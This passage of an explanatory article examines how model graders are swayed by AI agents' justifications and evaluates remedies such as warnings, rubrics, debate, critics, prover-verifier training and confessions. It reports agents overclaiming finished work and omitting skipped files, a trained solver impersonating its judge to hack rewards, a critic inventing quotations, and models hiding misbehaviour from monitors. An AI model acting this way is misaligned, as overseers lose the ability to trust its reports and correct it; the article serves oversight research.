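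Training on a model's ratings can produce false reports, as it did with Williams and colleagues' booking assistant. Yang and colleagues cite a related case, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learning to predict the output of an agent's tools began adding assurances of success to its predictions. These assurances raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. Neither case shows that graders' rewards produced the false reports in SWE-chat.

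To find out whether graders cause overclaiming, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks. Graders would see only the final report for one copy and would check the report against the record of the work for the other. Some tasks would have to be too long for the agent to finish, so that any claim to have finished them would be false. If the first copy then overclaimed more often on new tasks, that would be evidence that the graders had caused it. Smyth and colleagues did not test the cause of overclaiming, and the companies that train these agents are best placed to do so.

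## Changing what the grader sees and how it decides

Developers who can't stop an agent from writing misleading text can hide it from the grader, warn the grader about it, or make the grader work through the evidence in a fixed order. Most of these remedies make graders reject more wrong outputs, but often because the graders become stricter (a higher decision criterion, c) without becoming better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones (a higher d′).

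Strictness is useful when accepting a wrong output is harmful, as it is in training, but an evaluator can be made stricter without extra work. The judges that Cai and colleagues tested accepted 70% of wrong answers when they saw plain explanations, but they called only 41% "definitely correct" and the rest "probably correct". Accepting only answers rated "definitely correct" would have prevented many mistakes without changing the judges, though it would also have rejected some right answers. A remedy that takes extra work should do better than this stricter threshold.

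### Hiding the reasoning

Hiding text from a judge prevents the text from misleading it, but also removes any useful information the text contains. In *Gaming the Judge*, hiding the web agents' reasoning lowered o4-mini's recall by about 13 percentage points and barely improved its precision. If precision stayed at 94%, the false positive rate fell only from 6.4% to about 5.3%. On those figures, the judge became worse at telling successes from failures (d′ fell from 2.4 to about 2.1) and stricter (c rose from 0.34 to about 0.6).

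Whether hiding the text is worth this loss depends on how easily the judge is misled and how often agents write false text. Even if every failed run contained false claims of progress, hiding the text would help only a little with o4-mini, whose d′ would be about 1.9 with the text visible. It would help more with GPT-4o, whose d′ fell to about 1.2 when failed runs contained such claims. Without the text, GPT-4o's d′ would be about 1.5, even if it also lost 13 points of recall and kept the same precision.

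Hiding explanations did less harm in Cai and colleagues' tests, where average d′ was about the same with and without them. Their judges could understand a short answer about a picture without help, but a web agent's click often makes no sense without the agent's comment. Hiding explanations therefore suits short answers better than long runs.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The rule is meant to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. Earlier work cited in *Gaming the Judge* found that models can learn to conceal misbehaviour when training penalises what a monitor finds in their reasoning. The rule doesn't make graders harder to mislead in general, because they may still read a misleading final report.

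Giving the judge more evidence has a clearer benefit. Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges, and discriminability (d′) fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation type. With no explanation, d′ calculated from the average rates was about 0.46 with the real image and 0.14 with a blank one. With a plain explanation, it was about 0.48 and 0.21. None of the prompts they tested made nearly as much difference. This is a reason to give an agent's judge all the screenshots before working on its instructions.

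### Warning the judge

The warning in *Gaming the Judge* told judges to base their decision on the agent's actions and the screenshots, and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. It reduced the effect of false claims of progress but did not remove it. For GPT-4o, such claims raised the false positive rate by 27 percentage points without the warning and by 18 with it. For o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the increase shrank from 7.5 points to 3. For Pixtral-12B, a small open model, it shrank only from 36 points to 32.

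The researchers report that hiding the reasoning or giving a strong warning lowered recall by 10 to 20 points. They also found that the judges with the lowest false positive rates recognised the fewest real successes. They conclude that these remedies mostly change how strict the judges are.

To do more than that, the warning would have to reduce GPT-4o's false positives by enough to outweigh any loss of recall. Suppose recall fell by 10 points. To keep d′ at 1.2, the false positive rate on the rewritten runs would have to fall from 56% to about 38%. Since false claims still added 18 points with the warning, the rate on runs with the original reasoning would have to be about 20%, down from 29% without it. If the rates fell by less, the warned judge would be worse at telling good runs from bad ones.

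Vaguer warnings had almost no effect. Cai and colleagues warned ten judges either that an explanation might bias them or that it might be persuasive. The judges rejected 25.3% of wrong answers with the first warning and 25.2% with the second, compared with 24.4% with no warning. The web-agent warning may have worked better because it told judges where to look.

Hwang and colleagues added persuasive sentences to wrong maths solutions and told one judge to ignore any attempts at persuasion. The instruction weakened some techniques, such as appeals to consistency and pity, but not appeals to the judge's identity or to the effort behind the solution. These differences are hard to interpret because no technique had raised this judge's average score by more than 1.8% on the problems they used. They tested only wrong solutions, so it is also unclear whether the instruction made the judge more discerning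 or just stricter.

The persuasion effect also persisted when the same judge compared two solutions instead of scoring one. An appeal to consistency raised a solution's win rate from 36% to 42% over 100 questions, mostly by turning ties into wins.

### Rubrics, repeated votes and longer reasoning

A rubric lists what the agent has to achieve, so the judge can check each requirement in turn. In *Gaming the Judge*, the judge wrote this list itself, using the WebJudge method. The rubric reduced the effect of false progress claims for some judges, but less consistently than the warning did. Several judges still had increases of ten points or more.

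False progress may be an unfair test of a rubric. A fixed list of requirements should help most when the agent's text could lead the judge to change the task, reward effort or accept an excuse. It helps less when the agent claims to have met a requirement, because the judge can mark it as met because of the claim. WebJudge's instructions are also strict. For example, they require a failing grade if the agent searched with the right words but didn't apply the corresponding filter.

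Cai and colleagues tried something similar with five judges and 100 answers, asking the judges to consider correctness, agreement with the image and the quality of the explanation together. With plain explanations, the judges rejected 35.3% of wrong answers, up from 33.6%, a difference of less than one wrong answer per judge. The share of right answers they rejected did not change.

Evaluators can also ask the same judge many times and take the majority verdict, or let it reason for longer. The figures for these methods in *Gaming the Judge* must be relative increases, like the study's headline figure, which is partly why they look much larger than those for the warning. GPT-4o's false positive rate started at 29%, so a rise of 93 percentage points would have taken it past 100%. The table converts the figures to percentage points using each judge's starting rate in the main experiment, so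 the converted values are approximate.

| Remedy | Judge | What the rewriting added | Rise in false positive rate, as published | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning instead of none | GPT-4o | False progress | 27 → 18 points | 27 → 18 |
| Warning instead of none | o4-mini | False progress | 7.5 → 3 points | 7.5 → 3 |
| 32 votes instead of 4 | GPT-4o | False progress | 93% → 84% | 27 → 24.5 |
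| 32 votes instead of 4 | GPT-4o | Confident style | 23% → 15% | 6.7 → 4.4 |
| 8,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | False progress | 36% → 22% | 5.6 → 3.4 |

Using eight times as many votes reduced the 27-point effect by less than three points. Voting cancels random errors, but it can't correct an error that the judge makes most of the time. If a judge has a 30% chance of accepting a particular failed run, a majority of three votes will accept it about 22% of the time. But if false claims have raised the judge's chance of accepting it to 70%, a majority of three will accept it 78% of the time, and a majority of 31 about 99% of the time. Voting therefore helps most when the text has only slightly biased the judge, which fits the proportionally larger improvement it made against changes of style.

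Longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 more, but the benefit shrank at larger budgets. These figures cover only failed runs, so on their own they don't show whether the extra reasoning improved Claude's judgement or made it stricter.

Asking ordinary judges to reason before their verdict has not worked as well. Cai and colleagues tried this with six open models and converted the verdicts to a scale from 0 to 100. When the judges reasoned first, they rated wrong answers with a plain explanation at about 73 instead of 70 and right answers at 86 instead of 83, and the gap narrowed slightly. Explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by less than they did without reasoning, but those ratings started higher. With a different rating scale, reasoning widened the gap a little for plain explanations and hardly changed it for chains of thought.

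Hwang and colleagues found that step-by-step judging tended to increase the effect of persuasion, because the judge often incorporated the persuasive language into its reasoning. Extra reasoning may help only when the judge uses it to examine evidence rather than restate the justification it read.

### Answering first and deciding conservatively

Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence additions to the judge's instructions, including the two vague warnings. The others told the judge to be conservative about accepting the answer, to work out its own answer before checking the proposed one, or to summarise the explanation first. They ran the test on ten of their judges. Every answer came with a persuasive explanation except in the first row of the table. The values of d′ and c are estimated from the average rejection rates.

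| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| Decide conservatively | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |
| Beware of bias | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 | −0.93 |
| Beware of persuasion | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 | −0.94 |
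| Summarise the explanation | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.48 | −0.94 |

Cai and colleagues report that telling judges to decide conservatively increased the rejection of wrong answers by a relative 25% (6.0 percentage points), and telling them to answer first increased it by 13% (3.1 points). They also report that these judges accepted 11% and 12% more right answers than judges that saw no explanation, but the explanations themselves produced that gain. Compared with judges that saw the same explanations and no extra instruction, acceptance of right answers fell by 3.0 and 2.0 points.

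On average, neither instruction clearly improved discriminability (d′). Telling judges to be conservative reversed about a third of the criterion shift that the explanations had caused. Removing the explanations would have reversed all of it, with almost no loss of d′.

The gain from deciding conservatively varied widely between judges, and two small Gemma models account for about three quarters of the total. Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate rose from 25.8% to 48.5% for wrong answers, but also from 9.8% to 24.8% for right answers. Its d′ stayed at about 0.64, so it became stricter without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The other eight judges gained an average of two points, and InternVL3.5-8B became slightly more lenient towards wrong answers.

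When it answered first, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 37.4% of wrong answers instead of 30.8%, while its rejection of right answers barely changed (5.4% instead of 5.2%). This raised its d′ by about 0.16. The d′ of the other two commercial judges, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, rose by a little over 0.1. All three also improved when the explanation was a chain of thought. With persuasive explanations, answering first slightly lowered the average d′ of the seven open judges.

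A likely reason is that a judge's own answer helps only if it is usually right. Gemini 3 Flash had answered 73.9% of the questions correctly, the best result of any judge, and Flash-Lite 65.6%. The two larger Gemma models had answered only 40.6% correctly, and answering first made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. These are small differences on 180 questions, so evaluators should test the instruction to answer first on their own judge before relying on it.

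In these tests, the judge's prompt already included the explanation, which could have influenced the answer the judge worked out for itself. A stricter version would have the judge answer before seeing the explanation. Evaluating agents needs a further change, because the judge can't redo a task such as booking a hotel room to check the result. It could instead use the screenshots to work out what the agent achieved before reading the agent's account.

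### Committing to evidence before a preference

A judge that decides first may look for reasons afterwards. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a way of reversing that order, which they call Proof-Before-Preference. The judge compares two summaries of a document in three steps:

1. It writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, and quotes the passage that supports each note. It gives no verdict yet.
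2. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes, which it may no longer change.
3. It adds up the scores and names the better summary or declares a tie.

Tapwal and colleagues compared this method with asking for a verdict directly and with instructing the judge to consider the same four criteria before deciding. The judges were five open models with seven to nine billion parameters. In most tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the correct verdict was a tie. They then made one summary longer by adding redundant text, or more assertive without changing its facts.

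| Result, as a range across the five judges | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised equal summaries as a tie | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Shift towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift towards the assertive summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Changed verdict after learning that source labels had been wrong | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |

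The evidence-first method gave much steadier verdicts. Judges were more susceptible to padding and an assertive tone when they considered criteria without quoting evidence than when they gave a direct verdict. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that this is because an assertive tone can score well on criteria such as fluency. Hwang and colleagues found a similar result for step-by-step judging.

But a judge can be steady without being able to tell which summary is better. If it declared every pair a tie, it would recognise all the equal summaries and never move towards a padded one. The evidence-first method did make judges declare more ties. To show that it improves judgement, researchers would have to test it on pairs where one summary is known to be better and count how often the judge picks that one. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals and tested only summaries.

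Requiring a judge to quote evidence should help more when a claim contradicts the record than when it is only selective. In the Beppu case, a judge that had to quote the click on March 31 would be unlikely to then write that the agent had chosen March 30. But a judge could still quote genuine passages that support the wrong conclusion, as Wen and colleagues' trained model did in its argument about robots and aliens.

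### Why a judge's own reasons are a poor check

Model judges usually give reasons for their verdicts, but Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) found in *The Silent Judge* that these reasons can completely fail to reveal undue influence. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two responses and briefly explain the choice, using 100 pairs of answers to general questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt also stated who had written each response, or when. The researchers then swapped these labels and left the responses unchanged.

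GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the second 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was attributed to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% when the attributions were swapped. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when that story was labeled as written by a human and the second by a language model, and 61% when the labels were swapped.

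Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its reasons. Both wrote about clarity, completeness and other qualities of the text, as a fair judge would. Someone reading the reasons would have found no sign that the labels had moved the choice by up to 30 points.

The output format made this more likely. The judge had to give its choice before its reason, and a language model writes its output in order, so the written reason could not have affected the choice. Also, the prompt's questions were about correctness and clarity, so a judge had little cause to mention dates. Putting the reason first would let it influence the verdict, but it might still omit other things that affected the verdict.

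Some of these labels may be relevant. A recent answer to a factual question could be more accurate than one from 1950, but a judge that relied on the date for that reason should have mentioned it. The labels are also not justifications, so Marioriyad and colleagues' results don't show how often judges hide the influence of a full argument. Judges sometimes openly repeat an agent's false claim, as the one in the Beppu case did, and an evaluator who sees this has good evidence of a problem. Finding no sign of influence in the judge's reasons is much weaker evidence that there is no problem.

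A better check is to have the judge grade the same output with and without the justification and compare the verdicts. Any consistent difference must come from the justification, whatever reasons the judge gives. The evaluator also needs ground truth to tell whether that influence was bad, because a good justification should change some verdicts too.

### A grading procedure

The remedies suggest that a grader can use a justification without trusting it, by treating it as a list of places to look. The grader keeps the help it would lose if the text were hidden, such as the meaning of an unlabelled button, but gives a claim credit only if the record supports it.

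The following procedure is a proposal that combines methods researchers have mostly tested separately, and often on other kinds of work.

| Step | What the grader does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists what the task requires, without seeing the justification | Partly tested: rubrics gave mixed results with web agents |
| 2 | Works out the result from the record as far as possible, still without the justification | Partly tested: answering first helped some judges, but they could already see the explanation |
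| 3 | Reads the justification and lists every factual claim that bears on a requirement | Not tested as a way to improve verdicts |
| 4 | Looks up each claim in the actions, screenshots or sources, and quotes what it finds before giving a verdict | Partly tested: quoting evidence first gave steadier verdicts on summaries |
| 5 | Gives no weight to claims it can't check | Not tested |
| 6 | Decides whether the evidence shows that the agent met each requirement | Not tested in this form |

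An evaluator then tests the procedure on outputs with known answers and reports errors separately for correct and incorrect outputs. Cai and colleagues used this kind of measurement to find the shift in the criterion. It can check whether a remedy works, but it doesn't reduce the bias itself.

In the Beppu case, the stay had to start on March 30 and include meals. The rewritten text and the agent's answer contain four claims a grader could check.

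| Claim | What the record shows | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The agent selected March 30 | It clicked March 31 | Counts against the run |
| The system confirmed the correct date | The screenshots show March 31 | Counts against the run |
| The agent set the meal filters | It did | Supports the meal requirement |
| A room costs ¥15,325 a night | Any price found this way is for the wrong dates | Doesn't support the required stay |

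The run fails because it doesn't meet the date requirement, even if all its other claims are true. If the agent had also claimed to have compared every hotel in Beppu, but the record covered only part of its search, the grader would leave that claim out, which amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. When a requirement depends entirely on such a claim, the grader should mark the requirement as unproven and look for more evidence instead of guessing.

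Ignoring unchecked claims loses some information when agents are mostly honest. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, a claim to have covered everything had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.9, which would raise a 50% chance to at most about 66%. A grader that ignores such claims will reject or query some good work, but it will not be misled if training later makes them less reliable.

Starting from the requirements matters because an agent can mislead a grader by leaving something out. Some of Smyth and colleagues' agents, for example, skipped files without mentioning it. A grader that checked only an agent's claims could find them all true and still miss the omission.

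The procedure depends on a record that the agent can't change. It also takes more work than a single verdict, and a model that extracts or checks the claims can make mistakes. An evaluator could reserve the procedure for runs where the verdict changes when the judge sees the justification, although that would miss runs the judge gets wrong both with and without it.

Comparing d′ before and after the change helps show whether the extra work is worthwhile. The grader in the earlier example accepts 90% of right outputs and 57% of wrong ones when they come with explanations, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. If the new procedure brings those rates to 80% and 40%, d′ stays at about 1.1 and the grader has only become stricter. If it brings them to 88% and 35%, d′ rises to about 1.6, which means the grader has become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

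A small test could not reliably distinguish these two results. With 100 right and 100 wrong outputs in each condition, the margin of error on the change in d′ is about ±0.6, which is larger than the improvement. With 400 of each, it falls to about ±0.3. Grading the same outputs under both procedures would probably narrow it further.

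## Using opponents, critics and training to make explanations checkable

Most of the remedies in the previous section made graders stricter without helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones. Developers can also change the text that the grader receives, either by adding a second model that points out errors in the first model's explanation or by training the first model to write explanations whose errors are easier to find. Some of these methods have made graders better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but all of them still depend on the grader being able to check something without help.

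### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who usually knows less than they do picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models. Each debater gains by exposing errors in the other's case, so honest answers should win if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. A grader who reads an agent's justification that nobody disputes is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

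In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people, including members of New York University's debate team, play all the roles. The questions came from QuALITY, the dataset Wen and colleagues also used. The judges could not read the story, but the debaters could, and the software marked their word-for-word quotes. Consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

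When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate did no better than consultancy. The human speakers argued more skilfully than GPT-4, and they made judges more accurate than GPT-4 did in debates but less accurate in consultancies. The difference in skill may explain both effects. In human consultancies, 52% of judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilful consultant would do better. In human debates, 46% happened because the honest debater missed an argument or a piece of evidence, which a more skilful debater would do less often. But people and GPT-4 also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

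*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect with models as debaters. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% with neither the passage nor a debate; for human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. Selecting the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found the same result when models were trained to win debates against copies of themselves.

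The design of these experiments favours debate in two ways. The judges couldn't see the story, so part of the benefit came from debaters finding the right passages. The advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves. Consultants also had to lie half the time, while an ordinary model may be right much more often. Michael and colleagues describe their consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF.

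The judge in such a debate can trust that quotations are genuine but still has to work out what they prove. An opponent can help. In Wen and colleagues' example about robots and aliens, a debater arguing for robots could have quoted the lines that the trained model left out.

### People judging debates between models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with no access to hidden evidence. Across all their experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the arguments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

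The gain is statistically significant, but 57.6% is only slightly better than guessing. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Based on the percentages, one group had about 92 judges and the other about 80, so few that the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

Judges were right more often when they were confident. When Carro and colleagues pooled the participants who had read debates on their own or before a group discussion, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An evaluator could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, though this would take more expert time.

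Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 when judging from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A model judge can evidently start with a reasonable answer and abandon it after reading a well-argued case for the other one.

Rhetoric can still influence people when two sides argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read model-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, include logical fallacies or exploit anchoring, the tendency to overweight whatever comes first. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was accusing the culprit. The effects of the four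 techniques were too uncertain to compare.

The design probably overstates how well such rhetoric works. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the new fallacies or jargon. A live opponent might have pointed them out, which is the main protection debate is supposed to offer.

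Participants whose written reasons focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. Better detectives may pay more attention to physical evidence, so this doesn't show that telling people to do so would help. But it does fit earlier studies, where graders did best when they had something concrete to check.

### Training a solver against a critic

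Judging a debate between fixed models doesn't show what happens when the models learn from the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward. Their August 2026 paper compares ordinary RLAIF with a version that adds a critic:

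1. A model in the role of Alice solves a maths problem and writes out a solution.
2. The same model in the role of Bob reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. Training updates the model in both roles, while the judge stays the same.

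The ordinary version has no Bob, and the judge sees only the solution. The researchers used an answer key only to measure results, except in a third version that trained directly on correct answers.

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts matched the answer key less and less often. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and these appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

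With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training on correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but stability matters more when there is no answer key, because developers then can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training in time.

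Slower training may explain some of the stability. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Both changes would delay reward hacking even if the critic did nothing, but they don't easily explain the higher peak. The statistics behind that comparison treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

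Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limits, Bob rarely conceded by the end of training. He was instructed to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but training moved him away from this because his reward depended on Alice losing.

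The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely said that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable and brought her accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no reply. The judge therefore must be able to check an accusation against the solution, which in these cases only meant looking for the quoted words.

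These results all come from maths problems with a single correct answer and a model judge. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive or sycophantic arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones in subjective tasks. They also didn't measure how convincing people would find the wrong solutions that remained.

### Confident falsehoods and obfuscated arguments

A model judge can choose a false answer over a true one when the false one is more forceful. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one copy of a model explained the correct answer to a question, another argued for a common misconception, and a third chose between them. All five open models tested, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, sometimes chose the falsehood, often with high confidence. Confident mistakes were least common when answers were limited to about 90 to 120 words.

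Agarwal and Khanna's experiment is a harsher test than debate. They told the truthful side to be neutral and avoid persuasion, told the other side to be emotional and show no doubt, and let neither side reply. The experiment shows the danger of giving a small judge two unequal advocates, but it doesn't show that falsehoods would win if both sides argued equally hard and could answer each other.

The obfuscated-arguments problem is more fundamental, because it could remain even with skilled debaters and a careful judge. A dishonest debater breaks a case into many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, but nobody can find the faulty step. If an argument has 100 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 37%. But an opponent who challenges any one step will be wrong 99 times out of 100, and a judge who checks that step will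 usually side with the dishonest debater.

Word limits can't solve this, since they also prevent an honest debater from setting out a long but sound argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 as a partial answer. The second player estimates how likely each step is to be right, rather than having to locate the error. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of prover-estimator debate with language models and reinforcement learning. They report misaligned incentives despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

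The problem is likely to be worst when an agent's work is justified by a long argument, as in a research report. By contrast, a claim that an agent booked the right date depends on one entry in a record, so a grader who can look up that entry can catch any error.

### Critics that point out errors

A critic can also help a grader without a full debate. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to critique code for human reviewers. For training examples, contractors inserted bugs into model-written code and described them as a reviewer would. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than the paid human reviewers did.

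The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead the people it was meant to help. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms. The 63% figure should be read with some caution because a preference for a critique is a human approval rating, and training on such ratings rewards a critic for sounding right, as it does any other model.

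In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured whether a critic improves a judge's verdicts. A strong model solved programming or visual logic problems and argued for its answer. In one of the two conditions, another copy of the model independently said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

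| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Share of correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
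| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, it lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while recall stayed roughly the same. The judge therefore became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critique to read. Both conditions failed together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and five pairings are too few to rule out other explanations. A simpler prompt for the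 judge halved the gain in the first pairing, to 7.3 points.

One critique was enough, and further replies from either side made no measurable difference, so the method needs fairly little computing. On the programming tasks, two advisers who each solved the problem and defended their own answers didn't provide the same benefit, so the gain came from the criticism, not just the extra computing.

These critics had not learned from the judge's verdicts, and their mistakes were mostly missed errors. Bob, whose reward depended on winning, more often objected to correct solutions. Developers who train a critic should therefore track how often the judge rejects right answers as well as how often it accepts wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues also tried using the answer key to reward Bob for leading the judge to the true verdict. Bob learned slowly, although the same model learned to recognise correct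 solutions well in a separate test, so a critic that can find an error may still fail to convince a judge of it.

A useful critique gives the grader less to check. If a critic provides an input on which a program gives the wrong output, the grader only has to run the program on that input and know the correct output. An objection like "This code is fragile" is less helpful, because checking it may take as much work as reviewing the whole program. Agent evaluators could require every objection to cite a screenshot, file or test, and ignore any that don't.

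### Training solutions that a weaker model can follow

A tidy format doesn't make a solution easier to judge correctly. Kenton and colleagues also had Alice divide her solutions into short numbered steps, without a critic. Her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. Wrong solutions can also have neat steps, and a judge she could learn to fool still set her reward.

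Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, dealt with this by also training the judge. They used school maths problems with known answers and repeated the following steps:

1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. They trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The helpful prover earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.
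3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and trained it again, so it learned to catch the sneaky prover's latest tricks.

The method is designed to make a convincing solution better evidence of a correct answer. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the helpful prover learns to make more correct solutions pass the check, and the verifier learns to pass fewer wrong ones. In ordinary training with a fixed judge, nothing lowers the rate at which wrong solutions pass.

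As training went on, human graders with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small verifier had judged solutions during training. They became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The procedure therefore also produced a model that was better at misleading people, and developers would have to make sure they released only the helpful one.

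The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness. OpenAI also reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they graded solutions from a model heavily trained for correctness alone. A developer may reasonably accept somewhat lower accuracy if people have to rely on the solutions, and prefer the more accurate model if a program can check the answers.

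The main limitation is that training the verifier and rewarding the provers both require an answer key, which much agent work lacks. Developers would have to train on tasks with known answers and hope that the models still write clear solutions on other tasks. People must still follow each step and recognise false ones, which is much easier in school maths than in a research report. Elasky and colleagues note that the method optimises for legible reasoning rather than true conclusions.

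### A separate report rewarded for honesty

An agent's final report usually serves both to tell the user what happened and to earn a good rating. OpenAI researchers tried to separate these purposes in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, December 2025). After its normal answer, the model writes a confession in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and reports whether it followed them. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a shortcut.

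This is the opposite of Bob's position, since he was told to be honest but rewarded for winning. It also targets omissions, which a debate opponent can easily miss. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, agents that had to mark yes or no beside each instruction would have had to either admit that they had skipped files or make a specific false claim.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure includes cases where the model behaved well, so it doesn't show what share of the misbehaviour went unreported. The model would have hidden 22% of its misbehaviour if it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, but about 7% if it had misbehaved in 60%. The model often confessed honestly even before this training, and the training improved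 its honesty only modestly.

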